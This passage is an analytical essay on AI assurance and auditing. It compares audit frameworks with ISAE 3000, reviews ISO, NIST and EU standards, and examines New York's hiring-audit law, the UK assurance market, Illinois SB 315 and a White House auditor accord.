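| | SMACTR | Assurance cases | Carnegie Mellon framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | **Fails.** Company employees do the audit | **Fails.** The system's own team usually writes the case | **Partly passes.** The assessor is outside the project team but could work for the same company |
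| Public criteria | **Fails.** The company's own principles | **Fails.** Each team sets its own claims and limits | **Partly passes.** The rubric is public but loosely worded |
| Evidence | **Mostly passes.** Documents, interviews and tests | **Mostly passes.** Every lowest-level claim needs evidence | **Partly passes.** It calls for interviews, data, models and code, but the pilots used only interviews |
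| Form of opinion | **Fails.** Risk ratings and a repair plan for leaders | **Fails.** The team's own claim, not an outsider's conclusion | **Partly passes.** Four defined ratings |
| Assessor competence | **Partly passes.** Trained auditors, but no set qualification | **Partly passes.** Some methods require separate testers, but there is no set qualification | **Partly passes.** It calls for experts, but no standard qualification exists |
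| Disclosure | **Fails.** Findings stay mainly inside the company | **Fails.** The team decides who can read the case | **Fails.** Nobody has to publish the report |

**Independence.** SMACTR and assurance cases fail the independence criterion mainly because they serve a different purpose. In ISAE 3000's terms, SMACTR's auditors are measurers or evaluators, and an assurance case is material for a practitioner to check. Lam and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could verify the documents an internal audit produces. The Carnegie Mellon framework is easier to fix. It would need to exclude assessors from the same company and add rules on who pays assessors and what else they may sell to the client.

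**Public criteria.** SMACTR fails the neutrality test because the company chooses its own principles. With assurance cases, one hospital could allow its triage model to miss 4% of urgent patients and another could allow 8%. Both hospitals' arguments might be sound, but a reader couldn't treat the two approvals as equivalent. The Carnegie Mellon rubric avoids this problem by using the same grades everywhere. It is weaker on reliability because assessors may disagree about whether a project needs "many steps" or "some steps". Its consultation grades also fail on understandability because their wording is reversed.

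All three frameworks give more guidance on what evidence to collect than on how much is enough. This is a fairly minor fault, since ISAE 3000 also leaves the amount to professional judgement. The difference is that accountants make that judgement with formal training and a firm that reviews their work.

**Form of opinion.** Financial auditors normally issue a clean, qualified or adverse opinion, or a disclaimer, which means that they give no opinion and explain why. The lowest Carnegie Mellon rating, for inadequate access, means much the same as a disclaimer, but its place at the bottom of a scale makes it look worse than failing the baseline. None of the four Carnegie Mellon ratings shows whether the assurance was limited or reasonable.

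Competence is a problem for the whole field. Brown observes that the firms best able to test AI systems often lack training in assurance, and vice versa. Several organisations now offer certificates for AI auditors, but there is no equivalent of the qualification that a company's financial auditor must hold.

The disclosure test comes from the criterion audit, because ISAE 3000 requires a written report for the intended users, not the public. Kim and colleagues worry that companies will use assurance for show, but they leave the question of whether regular publication would help to future research.

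### Whether financial audit is a good model

The usual objection is that accountants agree on what makes accounts accurate, while there is no such agreement on what makes an AI system fair or safe. A model's behaviour also varies between runs. An auditor can therefore follow an excellent procedure and still have no reliable standard to compare the system with.

Brown replies that this confuses the procedure with the criteria. ISAE 3000 covers subjects other than financial accounts and allows criteria written for a single engagement. People developing AI assurance can therefore reuse its rules on independence, evidence and reporting, and concentrate on the criteria. Similarly, auditors could use ISAE 3000 for sustainability reporting before sustainability had a dedicated standard, ISSA 5000, which applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026 (IAASB, 2025).

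The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including their recommendation and moderation systems, and the European Commission based its audit rules on ISAE 3000. According to Brown, auditors handled questions about procedure well, such as whether a platform followed its own policies, but struggled to judge how the algorithms behaved because there were hardly any criteria and each audit firm had to develop its own.

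So the reply answers the objection about the procedure, but not about the conclusions. If two firms write different criteria, "reasonable assurance" from one may mean less than "limited assurance" from the other. Both the reply and the criterion audit also come partly from Shea Brown, since he is one of Lam's co-authors and BABL AI pushed for the Commission to use ISAE 3000.

### ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 42006 and the NIST framework

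ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes the standard's seven main clauses, which cover matters such as leadership, planning, operation and improvement, and an annex of 38 controls under nine objectives. An accredited body can certify an organisation, usually for three years with annual checks.

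ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements, including on auditors' competence, to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. This addresses one of the gaps in the comparison table, but only for people who audit management systems, and it doesn't qualify them to judge whether a hiring model is biased.

A certificate shows that the supermarket has a suitable system for governing AI. Brown points out that an organisation can have excellent governance documents and still deploy a biased hiring model.

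NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary, and nobody certifies against it. It has 72 subcategories under four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the system's purpose and context, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers the response to risks. In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI with 12 risk areas and more than 200 suggested actions. The NIST framework is useful for finding topics that an assurance framework has missed, but it does not set a pass mark.

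### European standards and the AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, and its heaviest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many hiring tools. European standards are meant to explain in practical terms how to meet those requirements. The European Commission requests a standard, recognised standards bodies write it, and the Commission reviews it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that conforms to a cited standard has a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements the standard covers.

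The first of these standards to be adopted is EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems, drafted as prEN 18286. Digital Policy Alert records its adoption on 12 July 2026 and its start as a harmonised standard on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it mainly as support for Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system.

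EN 18286 therefore won't establish whether the supermarket's data is representative or its model is accurate. Those requirements are in Articles 9 to 15, and other standards will have to cover them. The one on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment as a draft in May. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show that the requirements are met either. Dhiman calls it a category error to treat a voluntary certificate as proof of legal compliance.

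The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed the law's high-risk requirements and gave the slow preparation of standards as one reason. The requirements for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, were due in August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, were due in August 2027 and now apply from 2 August 2028.

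Lam and colleagues warn that companies could shape the standards to suit their own interests. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how they are written.

### Building a crosswalk

A crosswalk shows which parts of one document correspond to parts of another, such as the parts on the quality of training data. The supermarket's records, for example, leave out every rejected applicant, because it knows how long people stayed only if it hired them.

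| Document | What it requires on data quality | What the chain would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, control A.7.4 | Define requirements for data quality and make sure the data meets them | Write its own requirement and check the records against it |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and identify gaps and possible biases | Identify the missing applicants and decide how to address the gap |
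| NIST framework, Map 2.3 | Document how the team collected and selected data, including whether it is representative | Record the gap (voluntary) |

One report on the missing applicants could serve all three purposes, but meeting one requirement doesn't mean meeting the others. The chain could meet the ISO control by setting itself an undemanding requirement, while using the same data might still be illegal.

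Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026), in *UGAF-ITS*, built a crosswalk of these three documents for AI in transport. They broke the documents into 154 requirements (55 from ISO/IEC 42001, 37 from the AI Act and 62 from NIST) and labelled each by topic, type and the evidence it needs. They then compared pairs of requirements by asking whether both require the same action on the same thing, whether a single evidence document would satisfy an assessor for either, and whether meeting one always means meeting the other.

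For data, they started with 12 requirements. Checking quality and checking for bias are different actions, so they made these separate controls. They judged the AI Act the strictest on quality and based that control on it. A provision on using sensitive personal data to detect bias had no counterpart in the other documents, so they kept it separate. Repeating this process reduced the 154 requirements to 12 controls.

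Butt and colleagues report that an organisation could satisfy the controls with 20 documents instead of 37, and that the controls cover 91.7% of the requirements on average. They calculated that average after excluding some requirements, such as dealings with certification bodies. Including them lowers coverage of the AI Act from 92% to about 76% (34 of roughly 45) and of NIST from 89% to 76% (55 of 72). Many of the exclusions are sensible for a list of engineering controls, but a company still has to deal with the excluded legal requirements.

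Software tests of the crosswalk on four invented transport systems found no broken links between requirements, controls and documents. But these tests could confirm only that the catalogue was internally consistent. The published catalogue cites 12 areas of the ISO annex, but according to the paper there are nine. In the standard, those areas run from A.2 to A.10, so the catalogue's references to A.15 for human oversight and A.18 for suppliers point to areas that don't exist. The catalogue also lists A.7.4, the ISO control on data quality, under bias.

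Butt and colleagues do not claim that the crosswalk shows an organisation is ready to comply. They plan to have two practitioners label 30 of the requirements independently, and to revise the crosswalk if agreement is poor. That check should have come before the software, because everything else depends on the labels.

Dhiman's crosswalk is broader and less detailed. It compares the same three documents across five layers, such as legal purpose and evidence, and eight topics. It is based on document analysis and includes worked examples for a clinical tool and a credit-scoring system, but no field test. Most usefully, it keeps the risk assessments under each document separate. For example, the supermarket's software can be high-risk in law even if the chain's own measurements suggest a low risk.

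The two crosswalks also differ in how they treat Article 17. Dhiman places it under a topic for accountability, but none of the 12 controls in the transport crosswalk cites it. A company that relied on the transport crosswalk could therefore overlook the one article with a finished European standard. Both crosswalks are already partly out of date. The transport one gives August 2026 as the date for high-risk systems, though a footnote mentions the proposed delay, and Dhiman describes the harmonised standards as still to come.

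### What a comparison can show

Comparing documents is a good way to find missing content. For example, SMACTR has no stage after launch, while the AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems already on the market. Comparison can also expose weak procedure, such as the lack of any rule on what else an assessor may sell to the client. These findings take little work to produce, and anyone can check them by reading the documents.

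However, a framework can closely match a standard and still share its omissions. Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act don't require a provider to show that AI would work better than a simpler method. Someone who used these articles as a checklist would give the Carnegie Mellon framework no credit for including questions about alternatives.

A match between a framework and a standard also doesn't show that the standard works. If companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates had fewer biased systems, the reason could be that certification helped or that careful companies are more likely to apply for it. A difference-in-differences study comparing certified companies with similar companies that hadn't applied could help separate these explanations.

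## What assurance has achieved where law or the market calls for it

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. So far, few employers have published an audit, many of the published audits are uninformative, and the city has done little to enforce the law.

Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. Few AI audits are more clearly specified. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects applicants, this is the same calculation that produced the supermarket's ratios of 0.75 and 0.90.

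### Why so few employers published audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for audits as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer, in October and November 2023. Across 391 employers, the study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures might differ for supermarkets or warehouses.

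These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Employers can often decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose two supermarkets license the same software. One interviews only the applicants it recommends, so it needs an audit. The other tells recruiters to give the recommendation and the applicant's experience equal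 weight, so it doesn't need one. An outsider is unlikely to find out whether the recruiters follow that instruction.

Employers also have a financial reason to keep a bad result private. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a published ratio below 0.80 could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant build a discrimination case. The city's fines reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If publishing a ratio of 0.70 created a 5% chance of a $20 million settlement, the expected cost would be $1 million, nearly twice the largest annual fine. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

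### What the published audits measured

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.80. In the earlier study, only nine of 386 ratios were that low.

These two results are closer than they look. A full audit can have 23 ratios, for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and 14 combinations. If each ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of being low, the share of audits with at least one low ratio would be:

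1 − (377/386)²³ ≈ 42%

So employers do publish some unfavourable results, though the audits can't show how many others they withheld.

Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the auditor left those people out of the ratios. Suppose another 5,000 people, all from group B, applied to the supermarket without stating their group. If the software recommended none of them, group B's selection rate would be 10,800 out of 35,000, and the ratio would fall from 0.90 to 0.77. If it recommended all of them, the ratio would rise to 1.13.

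Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed enough information and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. The calculation assumes that all the missing applicants belonged to one group, which is unlikely. When the researchers instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%, still high enough to make a reported pass doubtful.

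Some audits contained hardly any information about the employer. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if the employers set different cut-offs. Auditors can also use test data when there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports did so. At least one audit used a random-number function to make up applicants' scores, so no one could learn anything about the tool from its results.

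The required calculation may also not reflect how recruiters use a score. For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If two groups each have 1,000 applicants and 500 from each score above the median, the ratio between the groups' rates is 1. But if recruiters contact only the top 200 applicants, and 140 of those are from one group and 60 from the other, the ratio between the groups' contact rates is 0.43.

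*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules also let auditors decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor gave "passed" verdicts even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anything.

### How the city enforced the law

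In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the responsible agency handled complaints and checked compliance. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the agency found one potential violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17.

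The agency relied on complaints, but applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know an employer is using, and an employer that ignores the law is unlikely to tell them. The agency has committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, though DCI sells the audits this law requires and benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

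### What New York's experience means for broader frameworks

The audit required by Local Law 144 measures one kind of outcome. It doesn't cover whether the employer needed the tool or whether recruiters treat recommended applicants fairly, so the law wasn't a test of an end-to-end framework.

But a broader assessment wouldn't have solved the law's other problems. The chain could still have decided that the law didn't cover its software, chosen convenient data or kept the report private. It might even have had more reason for secrecy, since a report with 82 grades contains more that an opposing lawyer could use against the chain than one with 23 ratios.

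The law may also have had benefits that these studies couldn't measure. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had chosen not to use its automated tools for jobs in the city. Others may have examined their tools more carefully because an audit was due. Nobody knows whether such changes reduced discrimination, partly because the law doesn't require employers to audit the human recruiters who do the work instead.

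### The UK market for assurance

Companies also buy assurance voluntarily, to satisfy customers or to check a product before they rely on it. The UK government's 2025 roadmap estimates that the British market contributed £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024 and employed about 12,500 people. It says the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall, which would require growth of about 30% a year. Third-party firms make up a fairly small part of this market, so the totals don't show how much independent assessment takes place.

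The roadmap identifies problems with the quality of assurance. Buyers struggle to judge the certificates that assurance providers hold, and no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, issues any of them. Providers have trouble finding people who understand machine learning, law and governance, and mostly train their auditors themselves. They also struggle to get information from clients, who worry about trade secrets or don't know what an assessor needs.

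The government considered three ways to improve quality.

| Approach | What it would check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | An individual's skills and knowledge | There is no established training route |
| Process certification | A particular method, such as a bias audit | It is slow and expensive, and the best methods are still changing |
| Accreditation | Whether a firm can do assessments competently and impartially | Few suitable standards exist |

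It chose to start with professional certification. It planned to set up a consortium that would write a voluntary code of ethics in its first year, help define the necessary skills and map the information assessors need. A separate £11 million fund would support new assurance methods, with applications due to open in spring 2026.

Experience in cybersecurity gives some support for not starting with process certification. According to a 2021 survey cited in the roadmap, approval under the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, took an average of six months to a year, and many firms opted out because of the cost. A similar scheme for AI could exclude small assurance firms and certify methods that were already out of date.

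Professional certification is a sensible first step, but it mainly addresses competence. A better-qualified auditor in New York might have refused to use random scores, but couldn't have forced an employer to commission an audit or publish the result. The UK's planned work on access to information may matter just as much, because even an excellent auditor can't assess records that a client withholds.

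### New demand for outside auditors

Illinois and the White House have both created demand for auditors of the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, by 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit requirement in detail. The demand from the White House comes from a voluntary accord that six companies signed in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies' commitments.

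| | Illinois law | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX |
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary |
| Timing | Annual audits from 2028 | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing an audit |
| Subject | Compliance with the law's safety framework requirements, and the developer's internal controls | "Model safety" |
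| Auditor | Competent in frontier model safety, with no financial interest in the developer and no payment that depends on the result | External |
| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | No date for a report |

Illinois avoids one of New York's main mistakes by using computing power and revenue to decide whom its law covers, since both are much easier to check than whether a tool "substantially" assists a recruiter. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a state agency, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone will be able to compare that list with the published audits and see whose audit is missing.

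The law does less to define what counts as safe enough. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, but each developer writes its own framework for assessing and reducing such risks. The criteria could therefore fail the neutrality test for the same reason as SMACTR's.

Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). ISAE 3000 could supply much of the procedure, but not a threshold for how well a model should resist misuse. Neither law firm mentions a minimum amount of testing or a required level of assurance, such as those Brundage and colleagues propose. The two firms also differ on whether state officials receive the audit report itself or only a redacted copy, from which a developer might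 have removed the evidence an official would need to question the auditor's conclusion.

Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) note in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law creates no licence, registry or disciplinary board for auditors. They run an AI assurance company and would benefit from a recognised profession, but the gap is real, since few firms have expertise in both auditing and advanced models.

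The White House accord leaves even more undecided. The companies must hire auditors a month before their minimum standards for internal controls are due, so the auditors may start without settled criteria. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, adds that the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". To check this, an auditor would need to know which systems count and how many failures are acceptable. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Basu (2026) summed up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

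Hiring outside auditors is still better than having none. The companies could give the auditors clear criteria and publish their findings, but the accord doesn't require this. Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal regime in place of its own requirements only if that regime includes independent audits, so a voluntary promise to hire auditors would probably not qualify.

### Preventing a show of compliance

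A company can hire an auditor and publish a reassuring summary without changing what it does. The usual remedies are disclosure, liability and accreditation, but each can fail if the incentives are wrong.

New York shows the limits of disclosure on its own. Applicants could rarely find the reports, and those who did learned nothing about whether human recruiters would treat them better. Publication may work better in Illinois because journalists, investors and business customers will probably read the reports, and they have more time and expertise than job applicants. A public list of the companies covered should also make it easier to notice which ones haven't published a report.

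Liability can encourage companies to fix problems, but it can also discourage them from looking for problems in the first place. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing unresolved risks. Illinois can penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework, which encourages the developer to keep its commitments but also to word them vaguely. The fines are also small for companies of this size. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million threshold.

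A safe harbour, which protects companies from some legal claims if they publish their audits, might have persuaded more employers in New York to publish low ratios. But it could also deny compensation to people harmed by a biased tool. A narrower version might bar regulators from fining an employer over its first bad audit if the employer fixed the problem within a few months, but still allow applicants to sue.

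Accreditation can keep out incompetent auditors, but a competent auditor may still want to please the client. The best evidence on this comes from pollution control. Wright and colleagues cite several studies that found regulated companies and third-party auditors supplying false data. One of them, by Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), was a two-year randomised experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

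For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. This changed the auditors' incentives but not their training. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. No comparable experiment seems to exist for AI assurance.

The risk of a catastrophe is harder to measure than pollution, so rechecking an AI audit would be harder and might have less effect. But the conflict of interest is similar. Illinois bans payment that depends on an audit's result, yet the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one next year. The state could assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a fund that all the developers pay into. The law probably covers only a handful of companies, so the state could also afford to have a second auditor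 repeat part of every audit.
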